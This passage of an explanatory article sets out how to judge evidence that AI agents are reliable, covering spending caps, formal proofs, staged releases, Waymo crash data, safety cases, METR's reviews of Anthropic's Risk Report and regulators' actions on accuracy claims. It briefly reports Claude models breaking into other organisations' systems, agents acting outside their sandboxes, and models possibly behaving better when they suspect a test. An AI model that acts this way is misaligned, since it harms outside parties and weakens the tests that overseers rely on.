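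The cap is not evidence that the agent works well. If the agent misdirected every payment, the shop could lose $1 million a day with every payment within the cap. The cap would also protect the shop less if it applied to each payment instead of each order, because the agent could split a $180 refund into two of $90, or get stuck in a loop and pay $100 fifty times.

Limiting the total refunded each day helps the shop less than restricting where the money can go. If the average refund is $40, legitimate refunds alone come to $400,000 a day, so the daily limit has to be higher than that. But if the tool pays only the card that bought the goods, a thief who talks the agent into refunding someone else's order sends the money to the person who placed it.

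Many teams already prefer such restrictions to measuring what an agent would do without them, but each kind leaves some risks. An agent with read-only access can't delete an order, but it can show one customer's address to another. Holding every payment for three days lets staff cancel a wrong one only if they notice it in time. A cap on payments doesn't stop the agent from misquoting the returns policy or turning away a customer who is owed money.

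How many errors staff approval prevents depends on how closely staff look. If 4% of requests exceed the cap, staff receive 400 a day. If the agent gets 1 in 1,000 of these wrong, staff receive a wrong proposal about once every two and a half days, and they may stop reading carefully because almost every proposal is correct. The shop can measure how many errors staff catch by inserting refunds it knows to be wrong. If staff catch 90% of them, approval reduces errors on requests above the cap about tenfold.

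### What a formal proof covers

A cap protects the shop only if the tool's code enforces it every time. Programmers can establish this with a *formal proof*, a computer-checked mathematical argument that a program has a stated property for every input its assumptions allow. For the refund tool, the property might be that no sequence of calls brings the total paid on an order above $100. The proof covers any calls the model might make, so it holds even if the model is confused or a fraudster is manipulating it. It also remains valid when the shop changes the model, unlike most test results.

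Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use.

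The project started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a library large numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude proved 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to the compiled programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

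There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs below that limit, compared with 2^54 for Dijkstra's multiplier. In some libraries, Claude had to fix bugs before anyone could prove that the code never crashes, including some bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs don't show that the 123 libraries are secure or correct. An image-reading library, for example, could turn every picture upside down without crashing. The proofs also don't cover functions that the test programs never call, or programs that run several threads. A library compiled for another type of processor has different instructions, so it needs its own proof.

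Other researchers have proved properties closer to what users care about. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified the messaging app Signal's encryption code. They proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the proof-checking program Lean verified. But the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the intended properties and the processor's behaviour. A mistake in those lines could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

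Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to deciding what to prove and under what assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this point, but their example supports it. An engineer at Anthropic had Claude describe one of the company's toolkits in formal terms and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but finding them didn't show that the rest of the code was correct.

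Proving the same kind of thing about a whole agent is much harder, because researchers can write down exactly what a processor does with each instruction but have no such description of customers. To state the property they want to prove, researchers would need exact answers to questions such as whether a customer who writes "fine, I suppose" has confirmed a refund, or whom to pay when a husband returns a present that his wife bought. No one can yet prove such things about the language model itself, either. The claim that the agent never misdirects a payment is also probably false, in which case it can't be proved.

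### Releasing the agent in stages

After an agent passes its tests, the shop can limit how many real customers it serves at first. The shop might give it a random 1% of requests, which is 100 a day. Staff can read all 100 conversations in five hours, at three minutes each. If the agent misdirects 1 payment in 100, the shop loses one payment a day instead of a hundred. After 30 days without a failure, the shop has 3,000 graded requests, as many as it needed to support the strict half of the refund claim. These requests came from real customers, so nobody has to ask whether they resemble real use. The shop can then raise the agent's share to 10%.

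At that point staff can no longer read everything, and the record contains only the failures that someone notices. A customer who is paid too little will complain, but one who receives a stranger's money may not. If only half of all misdirected payments are discovered, 3,000 requests without a known failure support an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the rate of such payments, instead of 1 in 1,000.

Failures can also come to light late. One of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems happened in January 2026, but Anthropic only discovered it in August, when it was collecting records to share with METR. The customers may also change as the release grows. Once an agent handles every refund, fraudsters have more reason to look for its weaknesses than they had during a trial with 100 requests a day.

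### What automated cars have shown

An operating record can provide evidence of safety, but building a long enough one can take years, as automated cars show. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

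That is the most favourable case. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the difference were 5%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. Testing for more common harms takes less driving. For example, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

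By June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Its published figures imply the following counts:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
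| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, and don't account for uncertainty in the human rate. They are narrow enough that chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference, but it is still unclear whether the comparison is fair.

The comparison group is everyone driving a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 2.49 in Los Angeles. The group includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the figures compare Waymo with current traffic, which is easier to improve on than a sober driver in a new car. Insurance claims suggest that the age of the cars makes little difference. Over 25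 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models.

Waymo also adjusts some of the data, assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Taxis driving without passengers have fewer people inside to injure, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is similar.

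The serious-injury row is the least certain because it is based on three crashes. Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Three additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for the result to be statistically significant. Its total is slightly below the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed even if nobody died. Waymo's record also supports RAND's conclusion about testing before release, since the company collected this evidence while carrying the public. The record combines many versions of the software, so it can't show on its own that the newest version is as safe as the average.

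### Which agents could have a record like this

Waymo can calculate a crash rate because it counts its miles. A federal order obliges it to report crashes, and injuries and airbag deployments are fairly easy to define. Police records supply a rate for human drivers. If any of these were missing, the evidence would be much weaker. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that automated and human-driven cars have, using reports from every company covered by the order. The comparison doesn't use mileage, so it can't show how often any company's cars crash. A list of incidents involving AI agents has the same limitation if nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed.

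The shop could build a record like Waymo's for its refund agent, because it can count requests, define a misdirected payment, and measure how often its own staff make the same mistake. Suppose staff misdirect 1 payment in 500 and the agent 1 in 1,000. If the shop finds every error and knows the staff's rate exactly, it needs about 10,000 requests for an 80% chance of showing that the agent does better. The agent handles that many in a day, though checking the payments takes much longer.

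Records of real use come fairly close to measuring how reliable coding agents are. A company can count the changes an agent makes and compare how often it has to undo them with how often it has to undo its programmers' changes. But it has to compare similar tasks, and a fault may not appear for months. The cases handled by an agent that prepares requests to insurers can also be counted, but those results arrive late too. For a general assistant that gives advice and does research, it isn't clear what to count as one task, which bad outcomes to include, or whose work to compare it with.

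### Safety cases and outside review

Waymo's record covers older versions as well as the current one, so the company justifies each new release with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions for each.

The claim in a small safety case for the refund agent might be that misdirected payments cost the shop less than $1,000 a day on average. A proof shows that the refund tool never pays more than $100 on an order, and a test shows that fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 goes wrong. The argument depends on the assumptions that the tool is the agent's only way to spend money and that December's customers resemble October's. Writing the argument down lets a critic find its weak point. For example, if the agent can also issue gift vouchers, the average loss may exceed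 $1,000 a day even if the proof is sound.

Developers of the leading models make similar arguments about much larger dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims to support its assessment of the risk that the company's models cause catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. One is that it is "very unlikely" that Anthropic has failed to notice severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way the current models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. In each of the four, the report calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

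Four moderately strong arguments can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Evaluation awareness could be a shared weakness. If models behave better when they suspect a test, then both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones may be too reassuring. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Another main claim in the argument is that Anthropic has considered enough ways harm could occur, which no test can fully establish.

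METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They were also not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

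So the reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion without accepting much of the case for it. This affects how long the conclusion will last, because a safeguard may still work on a more capable model, but an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with every improvement. METR's own measurements show that capabilities are rising fast.

The terms of a review also affect how much it can establish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if companies can veto reviews, the public can't know whether they have suppressed others.

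For its November review of another part of the same report, on the danger of AI automating AI research, METR had much more access, including to extensive data that Anthropic hasn't published. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026), published in May, had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and published an updated review alongside the original. These reviews found faults that a reader of the public reports could have missed, but METR still depended on what Anthropic chose to show it.

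### What a certificate establishes

Few shops could commission a review like METR's, so a certificate from a recognised scheme is an attractive substitute. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. The 2025 version required companies to follow practices such as keeping logs and planning for incidents, and to have outsiders run tests at least every three months. The testers looked for problems including harmful answers, false statements and unsafe tool calls.

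Such requirements show that someone independent has looked for known kinds of failure and that the company has certain safeguards. This helps buyers, especially since published tests for attacks such as prompt injection are rare. But requiring tests doesn't limit how often an agent may fail. If the testers ran 500 conversations and saw no unsafe payment, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, six times the limit in the refund claim. Testers who try to provoke failures also don't use the shop's mix of requests.

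Three months is also a long time when the supplier may update the agent's model in any week. A shop that buys a certified agent should therefore ask for the test report behind the certificate, to learn which version the testers examined, with which tools and permissions, how many conversations they ran, and how many failures they found.

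## Judging published claims that agent testing is solved

Several companies sell software that tests agents or restricts what they can do, and some advertise it with claims that no test could justify. The companies make different kinds of claims, so a buyer has to ask different questions about each. A company may have evidence that it hasn't published, but a buyer can weigh only what the company shows.

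### "Every possible edge case"

In May 2025, Janus, a start-up backed by Y Combinator, announced a testing service that generates thousands of simulated users, from angry customers to specialists, "to cover every possible edge case". These simulated users hold full conversations with a client's agent by text or voice. The client writes rules in ordinary language, and an LLM judge checks for broken rules, invented facts and failed tool calls. Janus advertises that all this takes less than ten minutes.

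Janus says real users trigger millions of scenarios, so thousands of simulated ones can't cover them all. Its announcement contains no failure rate for any agent, no error rates for the judge and no comparison between simulated and real users. That comparison matters most, because adding personas doesn't correct an unrealistic mix of requests.

Janus may still be useful. Its founders had built agents themselves and found that every new model or prompt change broke something. Running thousands of quick conversations should catch many such faults that a person trying a hundred scenarios by hand would miss. But Janus also invites clients to skip manual testing, and clients who do so can't find out how often the judge is wrong.

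In March 2026, the software company Inflectra made a bolder promise about a newer product, SureWire. It said it would help clients go from not worrying about their agents to "knowing they are safe, reliable, and effective" (Stansel, 2026, *Introducing SureWire*). The client describes the agent and any specific concerns, a group of testing agents designs and runs the tests, and the client gets a report on strengths, weaknesses and risks. The announcement included no test results, and at the time clients could only join a waiting list for a trial version.

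Testing agents may well think of attacks that the client hasn't considered, and a report of real weaknesses is useful. It is harder to interpret a report that lists none. For example, the engineers whose database stopped storing data would be very unlikely to have listed storage as a concern, so tests based on their description could have missed the fault.

### From 53% to 99%

GuardrailHub's *AI Agents That Actually Work* claims that the company raised the "reliability" of a small language model from 53% to 99%. Its service sends an agent more than 100 failure scenarios, grades it from F to S, and uses the results to generate *guardrails* (rules or filters that block bad behaviour). The advertisement doesn't name the model or tasks, give the number of runs, or define "reliability". It also claims 99% "guardrail accuracy", without explaining whether this is the same figure.

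Suppose the company ran 100 scenarios once before adding the guardrails and once afterwards. Chance could not plausibly explain a fall from 47 failures to one, but the second result would still be imprecise, with a 95% interval for the failure rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A bigger uncertainty is whether the guardrails would help with other requests. They may do little if GuardrailHub built them from failures in the same 100 scenarios. *AgentSWE* reports a similar problem with a database script that had been fitted to two examples.

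The guardrails might also raise the score by blocking replies. If an agent handles 53 of 100 requests correctly and a filter stops 46 of the 47 bad replies, only one bad reply reaches a customer. The company could then report 99% reliability, even though the agent completed only 53 requests. A shop might accept this if it has staff to deal with the 46 blocked requests.

A developer with no tests would learn something from 100 ready-made scenarios. But the cheapest plan, at $29 a month, includes 50 evaluations. If each evaluation is one run, a month without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 6%.

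### Methods from self-driving cars

Coval claims, more modestly, that methods developed for automated cars also work for agents. Its founder, Brooke Hopkins, built testing tools at Waymo. According to AIM Research's *Ex-Waymo Tech Lead Raises $3.3M to Make AI Agents More Reliable*, Hopkins found AI companies inventing test practices from first principles, although self-driving engineers had worked on the same problems for ten years. Coval runs thousands of simulated conversations in parallel, in which a customer might book a restaurant table or ask for something indirectly. Clients can define their own measures and check whether a new version of their agent does worse than the last.

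Hopkins's tools at Waymo tested each change engineers made to the code, and that practice should transfer well to testing AI agents. Evidence about safety transfers less easily, because Waymo's public case relies on hundreds of millions of miles of real driving, and a crash is easier to recognise than a misleading answer. A simulated pedestrian also has far fewer possible actions than a customer has possible messages.

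AIM Research reports no figures on how well Coval's simulations predict failures in use. Coval could produce them by forecasting each client's failure rate before release and comparing it with the graded rate a month later. Accurate forecasts for many clients would be better evidence than the founder's experience at another company.

### A $10,000 bet

Gradient Labs sells a customer-service agent to banks, insurers and other financial companies. Silicon Canals' *UK's Gradient Labs claims to have solved AI customer service for finance* uses the word "solved" in its headline, but the company's offer is narrower. Gradient Labs will pay $10,000 to a financial company that tests the agent beside a rival's if the rival's agent wins. The rival's agent wins if its customer satisfaction score is no more than five percentage points below that of Gradient Labs' agent and it automates at least as large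 a share of queries.

These terms are fairly generous. Suppose two equally good agents each receive 400 ratings, with 85% of customers satisfied. The rival would come within five points of Gradient Labs' satisfaction score about 98% of the time and match or beat its automation rate about half the time. Gradient Labs would therefore lose roughly half of these bets, so the offer is some evidence that the company expects to automate more than most rivals. It is weak evidence if a new contract is worth far more than $10,000, because the company could then afford to lose often. The published terms also don't require it to disclose lost bets.

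Neither measure shows whether the agent's answers are right. A customer may be happy to receive a refund that the bank's policy forbids. The company's founder, Dimitri Masin, puts the automation rate at 40–60% for current clients, so people still handle around half of all queries. Masin also reports that the agent had higher satisfaction scores than the human team at each of the last five new clients. If the agent and the staff were equally good, that would happen by chance only one time in 32. But if the agent passes the harder queries to staff, the staff also get the customers who are hardest to please, which would lower their scores. Masin says the agent handles difficult queries too, but gives no comparison by query type.

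One strength of the bet is that it compares agents side by side at the company that would use them, so the test can have the right mix of requests, which simulated tests often lack. A bank that accepts the challenge should have its own experts grade a random sample of conversations from both agents.

### Proof against written rules

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, tells start-ups in *Prove It, Part 1* that they need "mathematical certainty" about what happens when their AI is wrong, and describes two products that use formal logic.

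Automated reasoning checks test what an agent tells a customer. The software translates a company's written policy into logic and checks each answer against it. In AWS's example, a chatbot tells a customer that an 8% deposit is enough for a mortgage when the lender's policy requires 20%. The software detects the contradiction and suggests the correct figure.

AWS contrasts proof-based checking with statistical testing and writes that "there is no confidence interval" because a proof either exists or doesn't. That is true of the proof, but the software must first translate ordinary language into logical statements. If a chatbot writes that 8% "may be enough in some cases", the software has to decide whether this breaks the rule. A wrong translation can lead to a valid proof about something the chatbot didn't write. The product therefore has an error rate, which someone has to measure. AWS's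 article doesn't report how often the software misses contradictions or blocks correct answers.

The other product, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, checks what an agent does by intercepting each tool call and comparing it with explicit rules before the tool runs. A tool call has fixed fields, such as an order number and an amount, so there is much less to interpret. AWS is right that a confused or manipulated model can't bypass such a check, as long as every route to the tool goes through it. The rules can't catch every mistake, however. If a customer has two delivered orders for $54.04 and the agent refunds the wrong one, the rules may permit both the amount and the card.

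### A million steps without an error

A research result from November 2025 is more impressive than any of these advertisements, and its scope is much clearer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1).

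A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has less than a 1 in 10^455 chance of getting every move right. The researchers therefore split the puzzle into single moves. Each call to the model included the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. The model had to return the next move and the resulting positions, which the system passed to the next call.

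For every move, the system took at least three answers and continued until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs of confused reasoning. If each answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with each other (the worst case), the probability that the right answer wins by k votes is

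1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. With k at 2, that chance would be only about 35%.

The system, which used OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini, made no errors. One complete success doesn't by itself prove a high success rate, because a system that succeeds only 5% of the time could also succeed once by luck. But the number of undecided moves fell with each round of voting roughly as the theory predicted, which provides further support.

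The theory assumes that mistakes are independent, and the experiment shows why this needs checking. In an early test, the model attempted 10,000 moves in two separate runs and never got the same move wrong in both. In the full puzzle, however, some moves were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers tried a lenient rule that repaired badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the problem.

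Meyerson and colleagues state that they tested whether a model could carry out a plan, not whether it could devise one. They supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. Every move had one correct answer that they could calculate, so they could measure the model's error rate beforehand and choose the number of votes accordingly.

Very little office work is like this. Two good replies to an unhappy customer will differ in wording, so a system that counts identical answers will treat them as different. No one knows in advance how many steps the conversation will take, either. Voting can even reduce accuracy when a model misunderstands the task. If it misreads a refund rule 60% of the time, a single answer is right 40% of the time, but the answer that wins by three votes is right only 23% of the time.

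The shop could still use the technique for a narrow part of the job. Several copies of the model could each propose a refund call, and the tool would run only if they agreed on the order, item and amount. That would catch occasional slips but not a shared misunderstanding. The researchers go further and suggest that their approach may solve problems "at the level of organizations and societies", though they acknowledge that some important problems may be hard to divide into small steps. Their early trials on multiplying large numbers don't show whether the approach extends that far, because multiplication also has one right answer.

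### What regulators have done about accuracy claims

Regulators have taken action against several companies for claiming accuracy figures they could not support. These cases concern AI products generally, not agents specifically, but the evidence had faults that also appear in agent testing.

The Texas Attorney General (2024) announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose product used patient data from at least four large Texas hospitals to summarise patients' condition and treatment for staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates. The Attorney General found the figures "likely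 inaccurate" but didn't publish a corrected rate.

By the 3/n rule, supporting a limit of 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. If each check took a clinician three minutes, the checking would take 15,000 hours. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, but only those checked for severe errors could count toward the 300,000.

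Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The settlement involved no payment. In a statement quoted by Alder in The HIPAA Journal, the company objected that the agreement concerned only how it reported its rates, and that the industry had no common way to classify such errors by severity. The point about the industry is fair, but it makes a published definition more important. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), for five years Pieces must either define any accuracy measure it advertises and disclose how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also disclose known limitations and possible harmful uses.

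Another case involved the difference between test conditions and actual use. Workado advertised its tool for recognising AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Federal Register (2025) records that the claim covered all types of AI-generated text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, and that independent tests on general content found an accuracy of 53%. Even 98% accuracy on academic papers would be weak evidence of how well the tool judged blog posts.

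The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about such products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. The order doesn't specify how many test cases are enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard for AI performance claims is still developing but will probably require information about a model's training and testing.

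A vendor may also have influenced a test that is described as independent. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) describes an FTC case, settled in November 2024, against a company that had helped design a "third-party" test report and removed unfavourable findings from it without disclosing this. It also describes the order against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition as free of racial and gender bias and more accurate than any rival's. A buyer reading a third-party report should ask who chose the test cases, who paid for the report and who could edit it.

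The case closest to agents involved Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" that it claimed could replace human customer-service staff. The FTC's August 2025 complaint was mostly about promised earnings and refund guarantees that the company rarely honoured, but it also challenged the product's performance. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI washing case* (2025) quotes the complaint's allegation that buyers had to "pre-script answers for every potential question", which is impossible when customers can write anything. DLA Piper counts this as the FTC's twelfth case about exaggerated AI claims since 2024. In a March 2026 settlement, the FTC obtained an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because the defendants couldn't pay, leaving them to pay $50,000.

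In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service. SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that the agency has also confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, the inquiry also covers METR and reportedly deals with safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents acted outside their sandboxes. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has argued that companies are responsible for what their agents do, just as they are for other tools. But an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law, and none of these cases has established how reliable an agent must be.

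### Auditing a claim line by line

Suppose a supplier offers an agent with this advertisement:

> We ran 5,000 simulated conversations across 500 scenarios. Our AI judge passed 99.5% of them. The agent is production-ready.

This claim is better than many real ones because it gives the number of runs and the type of grader. A buyer who expects 20,000 conversations a day might conclude that 100 of them, or 0.5%, will fail.

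That conclusion depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge marked 25 of the 5,000 conversations as failures. If it misses 40% of failures and raises no false alarms, the real number is about 42, a rate of 0.83%, or about 167 failures a day. If it also wrongly fails 0.2% of good conversations, the estimate falls back to about 0.5%. The buyer therefore needs both error rates and the number of human-graded conversations used to measure them. If the supplier measured the 40% miss rate on 100 known failures, uncertainty about that rate alone puts the daily number between about 143 and 201, assuming no false alarms.

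Each scenario also appears ten times on average. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 conversations provide about as much information as 909 independent ones. Allowing for this, and still assuming the judge catches 60% of failures, the failure rate could plausibly be from about 0.25% to 2%, or 50 to 400 failures a day.

The supplier should also show the results for each scenario, so the buyer can see whether the 25 flagged conversations came from a few situations that staff could take over.

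Nothing in the advertisement shows that the 500 scenarios resemble the buyer's traffic. Suppose that 450 are routine and 50 are hard, and that 5 of the 42 estimated failures were in routine conversations and 37 in hard ones. The agent then fails on about 0.1% of routine requests and 7.4% of hard ones. If 30% of the buyer's requests are hard, the overall rate is 2.3%, or 460 failures a day. In this example, the wrong mix of scenarios distorts the estimated failure rate more than the judge's mistakes do.

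The buyer also needs to know what kinds of failure occurred. If 38 of the 42 were clumsy or incomplete answers and 4 were misdirected payments, the buyer should expect about 16 misdirected payments a day. Even if the judge missed no misdirected payments and the 5,000 conversations were independent, the upper bound on their rate would be about 1.8 in 1,000, which is too high to support the strict half of the refund claim, which allows fewer than 1 in 1,000.

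The advertisement also doesn't identify which version of the agent was tested. The supplier may have changed the model or the prompt since the test. Or it may have tried many versions on the same 500 scenarios and reported the best result, in which case some of the 99.5% is luck or overfitting.

Finally, "production-ready" has no testable meaning until somebody specifies a use and an acceptable failure rate. An agent that suggests films might be ready at 2%, while one that issues refunds might not be ready at 0.1%. On the assumptions above, an honest supplier could write:

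> In 5,000 simulated conversations based on 500 scenarios that we wrote, version 3.1 failed an estimated 0.8% of the time. We made this estimate after checking our judge, which caught 60 of 100 known failures. We found no false alarms. We have not compared the scenarios with your customers' requests.

This would make a poor slogan, but it would tell the buyer what to test next.

### How much evidence each claim needs

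Janus, Inflectra, GuardrailHub and Coval may all offer useful tests, since a test only has to reveal faults that matter to be useful. To show that an agent is adequate for a particular use, a supplier needs evidence about that use, and usually needs the client's help to get it. Nobody could gather all the evidence needed to support a claim to have a complete solution.

| Evidence | "Useful test" | "Adequate for this use" | "Complete solution" |
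|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Known failures, hard cases and simulated users | Fresh cases from real use, with a known weight for each type | Every situation in every possible use |
| Grading | Confirmed examples of real failures that the grader caught | Detection and false-alarm rates on the client's own cases, for each severity of failure | A grader that recognises every failure that matters in any job |
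| Number of runs | Enough to expose faults; 20 to 50 tasks can be a start | Enough separate cases to bring the upper bound below the agreed limit, such as 3,000 without a failure for 1 in 1,000 | No finite number for open-ended work |
| Rare, serious failures | Deliberate attempts to cause them | A bound on their rate, or enforced limits on the damage they can do | Proof that none can occur |
| Changes | A rerun that compares the old and new versions | A named version, an expiry date and a list of changes that require new tests | Proof that the result holds for all future models, tools and users |
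| Outside checks | Helpful but not essential | Access to raw results, and independent grading of a random sample | Independent confirmation of every item above |
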